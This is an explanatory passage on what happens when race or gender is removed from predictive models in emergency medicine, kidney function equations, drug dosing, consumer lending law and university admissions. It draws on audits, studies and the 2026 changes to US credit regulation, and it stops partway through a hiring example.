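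Overall accuracy was 76.75% with or without race, and the AUC was 0.839 with race and 0.838 without it. But the distribution of errors across groups changed a good deal. In the table, sensitivity is the share of admitted patients whom the model flagged, or 100% minus the false negative rate.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whom the hospital admitted | 43.5% | 28.4% | 25.1% | 31.1% |
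| Sensitivity, without race | 64.7% | 53.5% | 48.9% | 58.0% |
| Sensitivity, with race | 65.4% | 43.2% | 38.9% | 54.5% |
| False positive rate, without race | 17.1% | 11.5% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| False positive rate, with race | 17.9% | 7.1% | 5.8% | 8.9% |

Adding race doubled the gap in sensitivity between White and Black patients, from 11 points to 22, and nearly doubled the gap in false positive rates. Leaving race out therefore made the model fairer by the standard of equalised odds, without reducing overall accuracy.

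Accuracy barely changed because two effects nearly cancelled out. Across the 25,073 visits by Black patients in the test set, the model with race missed about 735 more admissions than the model without it, but raised about 774 fewer false alarms. It was therefore slightly more accurate for Black patients, and it was slightly more accurate for Hispanic patients too. It had learned that the hospital admitted both groups less often, so it flagged fewer of them.

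Whether that is a fault depends on why the hospital admitted fewer Black and Hispanic patients. If they were less ill in ways that the other inputs did not capture, the lower estimates are correct, and calibration conflicts with equal error rates, as it did with breast cancer. If doctors sent Black patients home when they would have admitted White patients in the same condition, the lower estimates reproduce that discrimination.

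The researchers lean towards bias as the explanation without claiming to have shown it. They note that historical treatment patterns can contain bias, and they suggest using race to audit such models rather than to make predictions. But they also say that their associations are not causal, and that race probably stands in for unmeasured social conditions. They don't know whether doctors or patients made the final decision, since some patients insist on being admitted and others refuse. When they shuffled the race labels, the shifts in predicted risk almost disappeared, which confirms that the model used race but doesn't explain the admission rates. The study has no data on deaths or return visits among the patients sent home, which would be better evidence.

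Leaving race out did not equalise the model either. It still found 65% of admissions among White patients and 54% among Black patients. Some of that gap follows from the different base rates, and some may come from proxies for race. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) warn in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* that insurance status and patterns of recorded illness can carry the effects of past undertreatment into a model even when race is not an input.

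### Three ways to take race out of a kidney equation

Kidney function is easier to study because researchers can measure it without relying on anyone's past decisions. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, in millilitres, scaled to a standard body size. A clinic can measure GFR by injecting a tracer and tracking how fast the body clears it, but this is slow and expensive. Laboratories therefore usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly.

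Earlier studies had found that Black participants had, on average, more creatinine in their blood than other participants with the same measured GFR. The equation widely used by laboratories from 2009 therefore multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.159. Its designers meant race to correct a misleading input, much as it corrected the recommendation letters in Kleinberg and colleagues' example. The usual explanation for the higher creatinine was that Black Americans have more muscle, but Horsfall and colleagues call this a conjecture.

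"Removing race" from this equation can mean any of three changes. Some hospitals deleted the coefficient of 1.159, which gives Black patients the estimate that a non-Black patient would get and doesn't change anyone else's. In 2021 the equation's developers refitted it to the same data without a race variable, which changes everyone's estimates. They also published a race-free equation that adds a second blood marker, cystatin C, a protein that nearly all cells release and whose level depends much less on muscle.

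For a man whose creatinine (S, in milligrams per decilitre) is above 0.9, the two creatinine equations are:

2009: GFR = 141 × (S / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black

2021: GFR = 142 × (S / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

For a 55-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 1.4, the 2009 equation estimates a GFR of 65. Deleting the race coefficient lowers the estimate to 56, and the 2021 equation gives 59. For a non-Black man of the same age and creatinine, the estimate rises from 56 with the 2009 equation to 59 with the 2021 equation. Doctors usually diagnose chronic kidney disease when GFR stays below 60, so the Black man's diagnosis depends on which equation they use.

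### How wrong each equation is

The developers tested their equations on 4,050 people with a measured GFR, of whom 579 were Black. In the table below, a plus sign means that the typical estimate was too high. Kidney function is divided into six bands, and the last two columns give the share of people whom the equation put in the correct band.

| Equation | Median error, Black | Median error, non-Black | Right band, Black | Right band, non-Black |
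|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race (2009) | +3.7 | +0.5 | 63.2% | 68.5% |
| Creatinine, coefficient deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | 59.2% | 68.5% |
| Creatinine, refitted without race (2021) | −3.6 | +3.9 | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, with race | +2.5 | +0.6 | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, refitted without race (2021) | −0.1 | +2.9 | 68.4% | 70.2% |

Deleting the race coefficient reduced both accuracy and fairness. It put fewer Black patients in the right band and left the results for everyone else unchanged, which widened the gap between the groups from 5.3 percentage points to 9.3. It also replaced an overestimate of Black patients' kidney function with an underestimate about twice as large. The exact size of these losses is uncertain because the sample of Black participants was small, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way on their percentages.

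Refitting the equation without race redistributed the error between the two groups but didn't bring their median errors closer together. The difference is 7.6 whether one deletes the race coefficient or refits the equation, because neither change adds information about why one person's creatinine is higher than another's. When the developers varied the proportion of Black participants in the fitting data, error shifted from one group to the other and the difference stayed the same.

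Refitting looks fairer on another common measure, the share of patients whose estimate falls within 30% of the measured value. That share rose from 85.1% to 87.2% among Black patients and fell from 89.5% to 86.5% among non-Black patients. This nearly closes the gap, but more than half of the change comes from less accurate estimates for non-Black patients.

Only cystatin C improved results for both groups. Most of the improvement came from the marker itself, since the version with race improved too. Once the equation included cystatin C, dropping race did little harm. Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern when they pooled earlier studies in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*. Creatinine equations ranged from 9.0 too high to 12.3 too low for Black participants. Equations that used cystatin C alone were on average 0.5 too high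 for Black participants and 0.1 too low for others.

An average error can also hide differences in accuracy between healthy and failing kidneys. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* followed Black patients who already had chronic kidney disease. Near the level at which doctors refer patients for a transplant, the equation with race overestimated their kidney function, and deleting the coefficient brought the estimates closer to the measurements. An earlier analysis of the same cohort, covering the whole range of kidney function, had favoured keeping race. Deleting the coefficient may therefore have made the estimates less accurate for most Black patients but more accurate for some of the sickest.

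### Earlier diagnosis and a place in the queue

A lower estimate of kidney function brings Black patients an earlier diagnosis, but the size of the effect depends heavily on whether laboratories delete the race coefficient or adopt the 2021 refit. Deleting the coefficient would add about 981,000 Black adults in the United States to those counted as having chronic kidney disease, according to *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*. For the refit, Harvard Medical School's *Analysis forecasts effects of new race-free kidney-function testing* projects 434,000 new diagnoses among Black adults. It also projects that 5.5 million non-Black adults would lose their diagnoses, whereas deletion would leave non-Black patients' estimates unchanged.

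Some of those new diagnoses will be false if GFR is the standard, because the refit underestimates GFR in Black patients. The diagnoses look more reasonable if the aim is to predict kidney failure. AJMC's *Dual-Biomarker Approach Best for Equitable Kidney Disease Risk Assessment, New Data Find* reports an analysis of 62,000 adults by Gutiérrez and colleagues, first published in 2022. Among people with an estimated GFR of 60 under the equation with race, the risk of kidney failure was 2.8 times as high for Black participants as for others. Under the race-free creatinine equation, it was 1.3 times as high, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

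The AJMC article warns that the race-free equation could make Black patients seem safer than they are. That looks backwards, because the equation gives Black patients lower estimates than before, which makes them look sicker. An estimate of 60 also now implies a more similar risk in both groups. The equation with cystatin C measures filtration better and predicted kidney failure better overall. But it left a large difference in risk between the groups at the same estimate, so a doctor who uses it has to remember that the same level of filtration can carry a different risk in each group.

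The old equation probably did the most harm in transplants. US patients can join the waiting list before they need dialysis once their GFR falls to about 20, and time on the list counts towards their priority. An estimate that is too high delays when they can join. In the cohort of Black patients with kidney disease, deleting the race coefficient made the median date of reaching that level 1.9 years earlier. The 2021 refit lowers a Black patient's estimate by only a little over half as much as deletion does, so it probably saves less time.

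National guidelines dropped race-based equations for transplant listing in 2021, but this did not restore the waiting time that candidates already on the list had lost under the old equation. From January 2023, the national transplant network required every kidney programme to identify the Black candidates whose starting dates the old equation had delayed and to apply for the lost time on their behalf.

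Khazanchi and colleagues (2026) studied this policy in 181,314 transplant candidates, 31.1% of whom were Black. HealthDay (2026) reported that 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting time by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years. The researchers compared the trend in monthly transplant rates before and after the policy began. Among Black candidates, the rate jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings and then fell by 0.10 a month. Among all other candidates, the rate did not jump significantly and fell at the same pace, so the policy probably did not cause the later decline.

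The jump is good evidence that restoring lost time helped, but it doesn't measure the benefit of the new equation, which was already in use for new listings. It also doesn't show how many Black patients now reach the list sooner. Garimella told ConsultantLive that getting onto the list remains the challenge.

### Chemotherapy and drug doses

The kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so doctors reduce the dose or choose another drug when GFR is low. A lower estimate can therefore mean that a patient misses out on a treatment. A common cut-off for cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the kidneys, is a GFR of 60. The 55-year-old man in the earlier example would qualify under the 2009 equation, but under either race-free creatinine equation he would be diagnosed with kidney disease and would no longer qualify for cisplatin.

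In *Effect of removing race from glomerular filtration rate-estimating equations*, Casal, Ivy and colleagues (2021) simulated removing the race coefficient for 340 Black patients who had joined early cancer drug trials between 1995 and 2010. The median estimate of kidney function fell from 103 to 89. The number of patients who would be refused cisplatin rose from 25 to 43. The number who would get a reduced dose rose from 10 to 25 for capecitabine and from 74 to 119 for fludarabine. The researchers warned that Black patients with cancer could end up undertreated.

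Two things weaken that warning. First, these recommendations were about as frequent with Cockcroft-Gault, a 1976 equation that has never included race and that many clinics still use for drug doses. A clinic already using it would have been refusing cisplatin to about as many Black patients before race was removed from the newer equation. Second, the study tested deleting the race term, which lowers Black patients' estimated kidney function more than does the refitted equation that replaced the 2009 version in national recommendations.

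*Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* (Costa e Silva, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a later study in which the same group tested the refit. Under the refit, the odds of being ineligible for cisplatin were 48% higher for Black patients than under the 2009 equation, and 27% lower for non-Black patients. But neither study had measured GFR, so nobody can tell how many of the exclusions were mistakes. Some may have spared patients a toxic dose. People with cancer often lose muscle, which lowers their creatinine and makes their kidneys look healthier than they are. In a Brazilian study of adults with solid tumours, the 2021 creatinine equation typically overestimated GFR by 10 points. For patients like these, the larger danger of the refit may be that it gives higher estimates to non-Black patients.

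Carboplatin, a related drug, has no single cut-off to cross. Doctors calculate the dose directly from GFR:

dose in mg = target exposure × (GFR + 25)

Every change in the estimate therefore changes the dose. *Carboplatin dose calculations for patients with lung cancer* estimates that moving from the 2009 to the 2021 equation would reduce the dose by more than 90 mg for Black patients, while for other patients the doses from the two equations differ by only about 8 to 21 mg. The choice of equation may hardly matter for other drugs. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* found that, among 300 Black patients, the 2021 equation had a minimal effect on doses of diabetes drugs and eligibility for them.

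In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several US pharmacy organisations called on clinicians to use the 2021 equation, adjusted for the patient's body size, for all medication decisions. It would replace the Cockcroft-Gault equation, which has no race term, although they present the change as a move to race-free dosing. Their better argument is about accuracy, because Cockcroft-Gault is based on 249 white men and laboratories have since changed how they measure creatinine.

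For cancer patients, though, switching equations without adding a marker may improve accuracy only slightly. In the Brazilian study, Cockcroft-Gault was off by more than 30% for 24.9% of patients, and the 2021 creatinine equation for 22.3%. With cystatin C added, the figure fell to 9.8%. Costa e Silva and colleagues suggest measuring GFR directly, or at least testing cystatin C, when a Black patient's estimate is close to a cut-off. That advice seems right, and it seems to apply to non-Black patients near the cut-off too, since they face an error of similar size in the other direction.

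### Lung tests and births after a caesarean

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical fields and institutions have moved away from race-based tools.

Removing race from lung tests, as from kidney tests, helps some people and harms others. Older equations predicted lower lung function for Black patients, so a weak result could pass as normal. Horsfall and colleagues review studies of the race-neutral replacements, which classify more Black patients as impaired. In one projection, the number of Black adults eligible for disability payments doubled, but more Black applicants failed the breathing tests for jobs such as firefighting. In another study, which gave American surgeons hypothetical cases of lung cancer, the new equations reduced the share of Black patients whom the surgeons would refer for an operation from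 79% to 53%.

Removing race from the calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean seems to have involved less of a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The original version predicted a lower chance of success for Black and Hispanic women than for other women with the same history. Its 2021 replacement leaves out race and ethnicity, and its inputs include whether the woman takes medication for chronic high blood pressure. Horsfall and colleagues judge that race-neutral tools in obstetrics have shown promise in improving fairness without losing accuracy.

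The old calculator may have had the same problem as the emergency records. Whether a labour ends in a caesarean is partly a doctor's decision, so the birth data used to build the calculator reflected how doctors had treated Black and Hispanic women as well as how their labours went. A low score could discourage the next woman from attempting a vaginal birth. A woman's blood pressure gives the doctor information about her health that does not depend on how other women of her race were treated.

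## Consumer loans priced without race or gender

When a lender's model leaves out race or gender, pooling the groups can make its risk estimates too low for one group and too high for another, as it did with cancer. Borrowers whose risk is underestimated benefit because they get cheaper loans, whereas an underestimate may cause a patient to miss a scan.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, in which Madison Coots, Robert Bartlett, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel audited a large American online platform. The platform makes unsecured personal loans, and its software approves and prices them without human involvement. The company gave the auditors every input to its risk model, which outside researchers rarely get to see. Their main dataset covered 79,251 three-year loans from 2019. The average loan was about $9,400 at an annual rate of 19.6%, and 11.3% of borrowers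 defaulted.

### The profit test

Comparing approval rates or interest rates between groups is a poor test of whether a lender discriminates, because a gap may only reflect real differences in risk. Comparing people with the same recorded risk factors doesn't work well either. A blind algorithm always passes that test if the comparison includes all of its inputs, since matching people get the same score.

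The auditors used a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed, which looks at how much the lender earns from each group. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, borrowers repay either everything or nothing, and the lender wants to earn 8% on average. The right interest rate r for someone with a 10% chance of default satisfies

0.90 × (1 + r) = 1.08

so r is 20%. Now suppose a blind model puts everyone's risk at 10%, when it is really 12% in one group and 8% in another. Everyone pays 20%. The lender earns 0.88 × 1.20 − 1 = 5.6% on the first group and 0.92 × 1.20 − 1 = 10.4% on the second. With accurate estimates it would have charged them 22.7% and 17.4%, and earned 8% on both. An unusually high return on a group's loans therefore suggests that the lender overcharged that group for its risk.

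Default rates can't reveal this, because in the example 12% of the first group and 8% of the second default whether or not the lender prices the loans correctly (assuming the price doesn't itself push people into default). Someone who looked only at defaults would conclude in both cases that the lender was too lenient with the first group.

Default rates are just as misleading about whether a lender approves each group by the same standard. If a lender accepts everyone with a default risk below 10%, and most accepted applicants are near 9% in one group and near 3% in another, the first group will default more often even though both faced the same cut-off. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. It arises because a default rate averages over all accepted borrowers, but only those closest to the cut-off show how lenient the lender is.

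Real borrowers repay monthly, and some default halfway through. The auditors therefore combined each group's loans into one stream of payments and calculated its internal rate of return, which is the annual rate r that solves

amount lent = sum over months t of (payment in month t) / (1 + r)^(t/12)

Since the platform couldn't ask applicants for their race or gender, it estimated both from names. For race it used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a surname with the racial make-up of the area where the person lives. Regulators also use this method. It gives the probability that a borrower belongs to each racial group, so a borrower with a 70% chance of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black borrower in the averages.

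| | Default rate | Average interest rate | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |

Hispanic borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers but paid a higher rate, and the lender earned about the same from both. Black borrowers defaulted more often than Hispanic borrowers yet paid a slightly lower rate. Women and men paid almost the same rate, although men defaulted more. By the profit test, the lender undercharged Black borrowers and men for their risk, compared with other borrowers, and overcharged women.

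### Other explanations for the gaps

Lenders often want a higher return on riskier loans, and this one sets profit targets that rise with the expected loss. It earned lower returns on loans to Black borrowers and men, even though they were among the riskiest borrowers and its profit targets for them were among the highest.

The gaps remained when the auditors accounted for the possibility that Black borrowers and men shop around more and accept only bargains. They used a second dataset of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what the lender would have earned if all approved applicants had taken the loan they first requested. For race, the acceptance rates are also evidence against the shopping explanation, since 16.4% of approved Black applicants accepted an offer, compared with 13.4% of approved White applicants. Men did accept less often than women (13.8% against 15.4%), so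 for gender the evidence against it comes only from the estimate.

The auditors favor the explanation that the lender's risk model is miscalibrated. The lender wouldn't release its risk scores, so the auditors trained a substitute model on the same inputs, without race or gender, and checked its predictions on loans it hadn't seen. The predictions were about right for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but clearly too low for Black borrowers and slightly too high for women.

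A second check uses the rates borrowers paid instead of the substitute model. The lender charges more to people it considers riskier, so borrowers who pay the same rate should have roughly the same predicted risk. Among borrowers who paid the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. The lender's real model therefore probably makes the same errors as the substitute.

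It is less clear what information the inputs are missing. The auditors suggest that people with the same income and credit record may differ in whether friends or relatives can help them through a bad month. The pandemic may also have contributed, because people who borrowed in 2019 were still repaying in 2020 and 2021, when job losses and relief payments may have affected the groups differently. If so, some of the miscalibration may be specific to those years.

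### What changes when the model uses race and gender

The auditors then trained a group-aware model, which took the estimated probabilities of race and gender as inputs. Its predictions matched observed default rates in every group. The auditors also estimated how the lender's decisions would change if it switched to this model.

| | Approval rate | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | down 3 points | up 0.8 points |
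| White, Hispanic and Asian | up about 1 point | little change |
| Women | up 1.5 points | little change |
| Men | down 0.5 points | up 0.3 points |

The AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. As in the breast cancer case, the AUC therefore gives little sign of the problem.

Even if the blind model overcharges women, their average rate would hardly move. One likely reason is that the newly approved women would be riskier than those the lender already accepts, so they would pay higher rates, which could offset reductions for other women.

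This is not a clear double loss, because the difference in AUC is too small to count as a loss of performance. Whether blindness made the model less fair depends on what fairness means. If it means charging people according to their real risk, the blind model was less fair, because it charged women too much and Black borrowers too little. By the standard of access to credit, blindness hurt women and helped Black applicants. Defending the aware model as fairer means accepting that it would refuse more Black applicants and charge the rest more.

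For women, the case for the aware model is strong. The blind model turns away some women whom the lender would accept if it judged their risk correctly, which seems to help neither them nor the lender. The case is less clear for race. If Black borrowers default more because their families have less wealth to fall back on, partly because of past discrimination, then accurate pricing charges them for the effects of that discrimination. But a loan that someone can't repay may not help them, since a default damages their credit record. The price difference is modest and probably matters less than the refusals. On the average loan to a Black borrower in the 2019 data, $8,668, an extra 0.8 points comes to about $130 over three years.

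Within each racial group, the lender earned more on loans to women than on loans to men. The error that favours Black borrowers and the error that penalises women therefore partly offset each other for Black women.

### How far the audit can be trusted

The audit covers one lender, but the auditors cite other studies that found similar errors, including consumer credit scores that underestimate risk for Black borrowers and subprime scores that overestimate it for women. These findings don't show that algorithms generally favour Black borrowers. *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier paper, also co-written by Bartlett, showing that online lenders in the US charged Black and Latino borrowers more than White borrowers whose records looked the same.

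Estimating race from names and addresses mixes the groups together, which probably makes the measured gaps smaller than the real ones. The aware model was also trained on these BISG probabilities instead of people's actual race, so some of what it learned from them may have been about neighbourhoods.

The profit test is also a weak check on approvals, because a lender that turned away Black applicants at random and priced the remaining loans accurately would pass. The estimated changes in approval rates come from the substitute model, and nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the auditors present them only as an illustration.

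### Simulating different laws on gender data

The audit examined a lender under one set of laws, whereas Stephanie Kelley, Anton Ovchinnikov and two colleagues compared three in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (2022). They used a large public dataset from a global online lender to train models under each. Ovchinnikov describes the three legal regimes in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (2022). The first allows lenders to collect applicants' gender and use it in their models. The second allows them to collect it but not to use it as an input to the models that judge applicants. The third, which resembles the US rules for personal loans, prohibits both collecting and using it.

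Banning the use of gender "substantially" increased discrimination and slightly reduced the lender's profit. Of the lending studies, this one comes closest to showing a loss in both fairness and performance. Like the audit, it found that ignoring gender makes lending less fair. It did not examine the effect of ignoring race, which the audit found gave the disadvantaged group cheaper loans.

The researchers also found that the way excluding gender increases discrimination depends on the kind of model. In logistic regression, leaving out gender shifts its effect onto correlated inputs, which statisticians call omitted variable bias. Machine learning involves an additional stage, in which the training procedure selects from an online lender's many overlapping inputs and combines them into new ones. Without gender, the procedure selected and combined inputs differently, which increased discrimination.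 A lender therefore can't expect to fix the model by adjusting a single weight afterwards.

Machine learning models were still less discriminatory and more profitable than logistic regression under all three regimes, so a lender can reduce discrimination by using them even though it can't change the law.

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues tried several remedies that keep recorded gender out of the model's inputs. They rebalanced the training data by gender, discarding some records from the larger group or repeating some from the smaller one. They also chose the model's settings by checking how each choice affected men and women. All of these reduced discrimination but lowered predictive quality and profit by varying amounts. Estimating each applicant's gender and using the estimate reduced discrimination further, with a negligible effect on predictive quality and a slight gain in profit.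 Rebalancing requires knowing the gender of past borrowers, so a lender banned from collecting gender would have to estimate it first.

### Separate models for women and men in Mexico

Mexico does not restrict the use of gender in credit scores. Since 2021 its rules have required banks to assume a lower chance of default for women when setting aside reserves against loans. Chioda and colleagues worked there with RappiCard, a credit card company partly owned by the delivery app Rappi, to predict which applicants without a credit score would fall more than 60 days behind on their payments. Their data covered 123,042 cardholders, 46,928 of them women, and included what people had ordered through the app.

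The study compared a pooled model, trained on everyone, with separate models for women and men. The pooled model had gender as an input, so the study can't show what happens when a lender removes gender. It tests whether a model with that input still misses differences in how men's and women's behaviour predicts default, much as the colorectal cancer model needed an extra term to give family history a different weight for Black patients.

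The researchers assumed that the lender would approve anyone with a predicted risk of default of 20% or less.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by both approaches | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Approved only by the pooled model | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Approved only by the separate models | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| Rejected by both | 40.2% | 42.6% |

The separate models would approve 12.3% of the women whom the pooled model rejected, and reject 4.0% of the women whom it approved. Chioda and colleagues conclude that separate models make lending fairer without a meaningful loss of accuracy, as the overall AUC was 0.750 with separate models and 0.752 with the pooled model. Overfitting, which spoiled the separate models for colorectal cancer, was evidently a minor problem here because there were so many borrowers of each gender.

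The gain in fairness is less certain. Adding up the rows, the pooled model approved 54.2% of women and 54.8% of men, which is close to demographic parity. The separate models approved 57.7% of women and 54.6% of men, a gap of 3 points in women's favour. That gap may be justified if the additional women are good risks, but the separate models ranked women slightly less accurately than the pooled model (an AUC of 0.740 against 0.744), and the default rate among approved borrowers rose from 9.8% to 10.2%. Together with the approval rates, this implies about 2% more borrowers and about 6% more defaults, so the net gain in lending came from people riskier than the average cardholder. They may still be worth lending to, since borrowers near a cut-off are always riskier than average. But the study doesn't establish that the pooled model had been treating women unfairly.

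Chioda and colleagues say their findings add to the evidence that gender-blind rules could worsen the inequities they were meant to fix. The audit and the simulated regimes support that claim better than the Mexican data do.

### Why US lenders can't make the correction

The aware model in the audit would be illegal in the United States. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned credit discrimination by sex and marital status, and Congress added race, age and other characteristics in 1976. Under the official commentary on the regulation that implements the act, a credit score may include age as long as it doesn't count against the elderly, but "no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable."

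Until 2026, the lender could also have faced a disparate impact claim for using the blind model. A borrower could bring such a claim against a neutral policy by showing that it produced a statistically significant gap between groups. The lender then had to show that the policy was necessary for a legitimate purpose. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* reports that courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification, and have rejected appeals to market forces. A lender could not easily use creditworthiness to defend a model that charges women more than their risk warrants. But including gender in the model could expose the lender to a claim of disparate treatment.

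The CFPB ended the first of those threats under the credit act when it removed the effects test. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement before the new rule took effect. The rule, set out in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), replaces language that had stood since 1977. It keeps the ban on using race or gender as a variable. Neutral criteria now violate the regulation only if a lender designs or applies them as proxies, intending to favour or disfavour a group.

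The legal argument depends on the wording of the act. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which bans practices that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The bureau argues that the credit act has no such language and prohibits only intentional discrimination. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a creditor's practices. They also cite decades of agency practice and two appeals court decisions that recognised such claims, though the bureau says those decisions contain little analysis. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit act allows disparate-impact claims.

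Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Some warned that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The bureau replied that disparate-impact liability burdens AI developers and could hold back models that expand access to credit, and that Congress had made the choice in any case. It also worries that such liability pushes lenders to consider race to avoid gaps between groups. The audit partly supports this concern, since the surest correction it identified was to use race and gender directly.

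An industry group told the bureau, correctly, that lenders already have every incentive to lend to creditworthy people. The audited lender would presumably like to approve more women who repay. To do so legally, it would have to find other inputs that explain why women default less than the model predicts, and the auditors doubt that anyone knows what those inputs are. The remedies from the simulated regimes might help, but under the new rule, a lender that fed an estimate of gender into its model would risk being accused of using an intentional proxy.

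The rule also no longer allows for-profit lenders to use race, colour, national origin or sex as a condition of eligibility for special purpose credit programmes. These programmes extend loans to groups that would otherwise struggle to get them.

Disparate-impact liability still applies to some lending. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages but not the unsecured loans in the audit. Some state laws also impose it. But federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing it, so unless a state steps in, a mortgage applicant would probably have to sue.

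Two lawsuits seek to overturn the new credit rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington in May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it remains in force. The last written arguments are due on January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, which expects the losing side to appeal and the case to reach the Supreme Court. The second is the October suit by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers, which, as Rouzer describes it, also challenges the limits on special purpose programmes and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. Neither suit challenges the ban on using race or gender as a variable in a credit score. If the plaintiffs win, a lender still won't be able to give its model applicants' gender, but it will again risk a disparate-impact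 claim if the model overcharges women.

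## University admissions ranked without race

In the lending audit, a model that used race was more accurate but would have refused loans to more Black applicants. In university admissions, more accurate predictions can instead lead to more Black applicants being admitted. A university that wants a diverse class needs to know which Black applicants are likely to do well, and a model that ignores race can pick the wrong ones.

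### A simulated class

Kleinberg and colleagues simulated this with data from the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988, in which the US Department of Education followed a representative sample of eighth-graders until 2000. They kept 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. They used school records, including tests in maths, reading, science and social studies, to predict whether each student's college grade average would fall below 2.75, roughly a B minus.

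The researchers compared a model that used race, a model that left it out, and a third that left it out and had its inputs adjusted so that Black and white students had the same average on each. They then asked how many Black students a college could admit using each model if it kept the share of its class with grades below 2.75 at 14%. Black students made up 19% of the class with the model that used race, 11% with the adjusted inputs, and 7% with the model that left race out without adjusting the inputs.

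Under every model, admitting more Black students raised the share of the class below 2.75. If a college using the blind model increased its share of Black students from 7% to 10%, more than 14% of its students would fall below 2.75, and it would still have only about half as many Black students as a college using the aware model. The blind model is therefore both less accurate and less fair, if fairness means the representation of Black students.

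Even the college with the blind model used race to choose its students. In all three cases, the researchers ranked Black and white applicants on separate lists and decided how far down each list to go. Only the predictions were blind, so we can't learn from the simulation what happens when a college ignores race altogether. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because the sample included few Black students and they attended many colleges, whose grading standards presumably differed.

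### Why equal averages are not enough

Because the lists were separate, raising or lowering every Black applicant's score by the same amount would not have changed who got in. The whole gap between 7% and 19% must come from the order of applicants within each list. The blind model put some students near the top of the risk range, although the aware model correctly put them in the safest tenth, so a college using the blind model would reject some Black applicants who would have done well and admit others who would do worse.

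This happens when the same school record predicts different results in different groups, as family history did with colorectal cancer. Suppose, for illustration, that college performance depends on a test score and school grades, both measured in points above or below average, and that the right formulas are:

White applicants: 3 × test + 1 × grades

Black applicants: 1 × test + 3 × grades

If 90% of the training data come from white students, a blind model will learn something close to 2.8 × test + 1.2 × grades. Suppose one Black applicant is 2 points above average on the test and has average grades, while another has an average test score and grades 1 point above average. The right formula gives them 2 and 3, so the second applicant is the better choice. The blind model gives them 5.6 and 1.2, so it ranks the first applicant higher.

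Adjusting the inputs doesn't fix this. If Black applicants score 1 point lower on the test on average, the adjustment adds a point to both applicants' test scores. The blind formula then gives them 8.4 and 4.0, still in the wrong order. The adjustment helped somewhat in the simulation, probably because the researchers refitted the model afterwards. Equal averages reduce the omitted variable bias that affected the lending models, but the model still has to apply one set of weights to everyone.

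Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate why the same record might mean different things for different applicants. In their example, two applicants both score 1,100 on the SAT, the American admissions test. One attends school in a rich Chicago suburb, and the other lives in a poor neighbourhood with one of the city's highest murder rates. The second applicant almost certainly had to overcome more to get the same score. But this example is as much about money as about race, and a model could learn much of the difference from the applicant's school and neighbourhood.

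### Rewarding long hair

Some designers train a group-blind model with a penalty for gaps between groups. Since the finished model doesn't take the protected attribute as an input, it can close the gap only by giving higher scores for traits that are more common in the disadvantaged group.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, showed the result with invented data on 2,000 job candidates. An employer had hired based only on experience, and a candidate with about 10 years had a 50% chance of getting a job. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, so the employer hired far more men. The data also included hair length, which had no effect on past hiring. On a scale from 0 to 35, women averaged 17.5 and men about 8.

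The sexes differ on average by 6 years of experience and just under 10 points of hair, so for one gap to cancel the other, each point of hair has to count as about 0.62 years. The table shows how four made-up candidates score under such a rule. To be hired, a candidate needs a score of at least 16, which is close to the average for both sexes.

| | Years of experience | Hair length | Hired on experience alone | New score | Hired under the new rule |
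|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haired woman | 12 | 3 | Yes | 13.9 | No |
| Long-haired woman | 6 | 22 | No | 19.6 | Yes |
| Short-haired man | 12 | 5 | Yes | 15.1 | No |
| Long-haired man | 8 | 18 | No | 19.2 | Yes |

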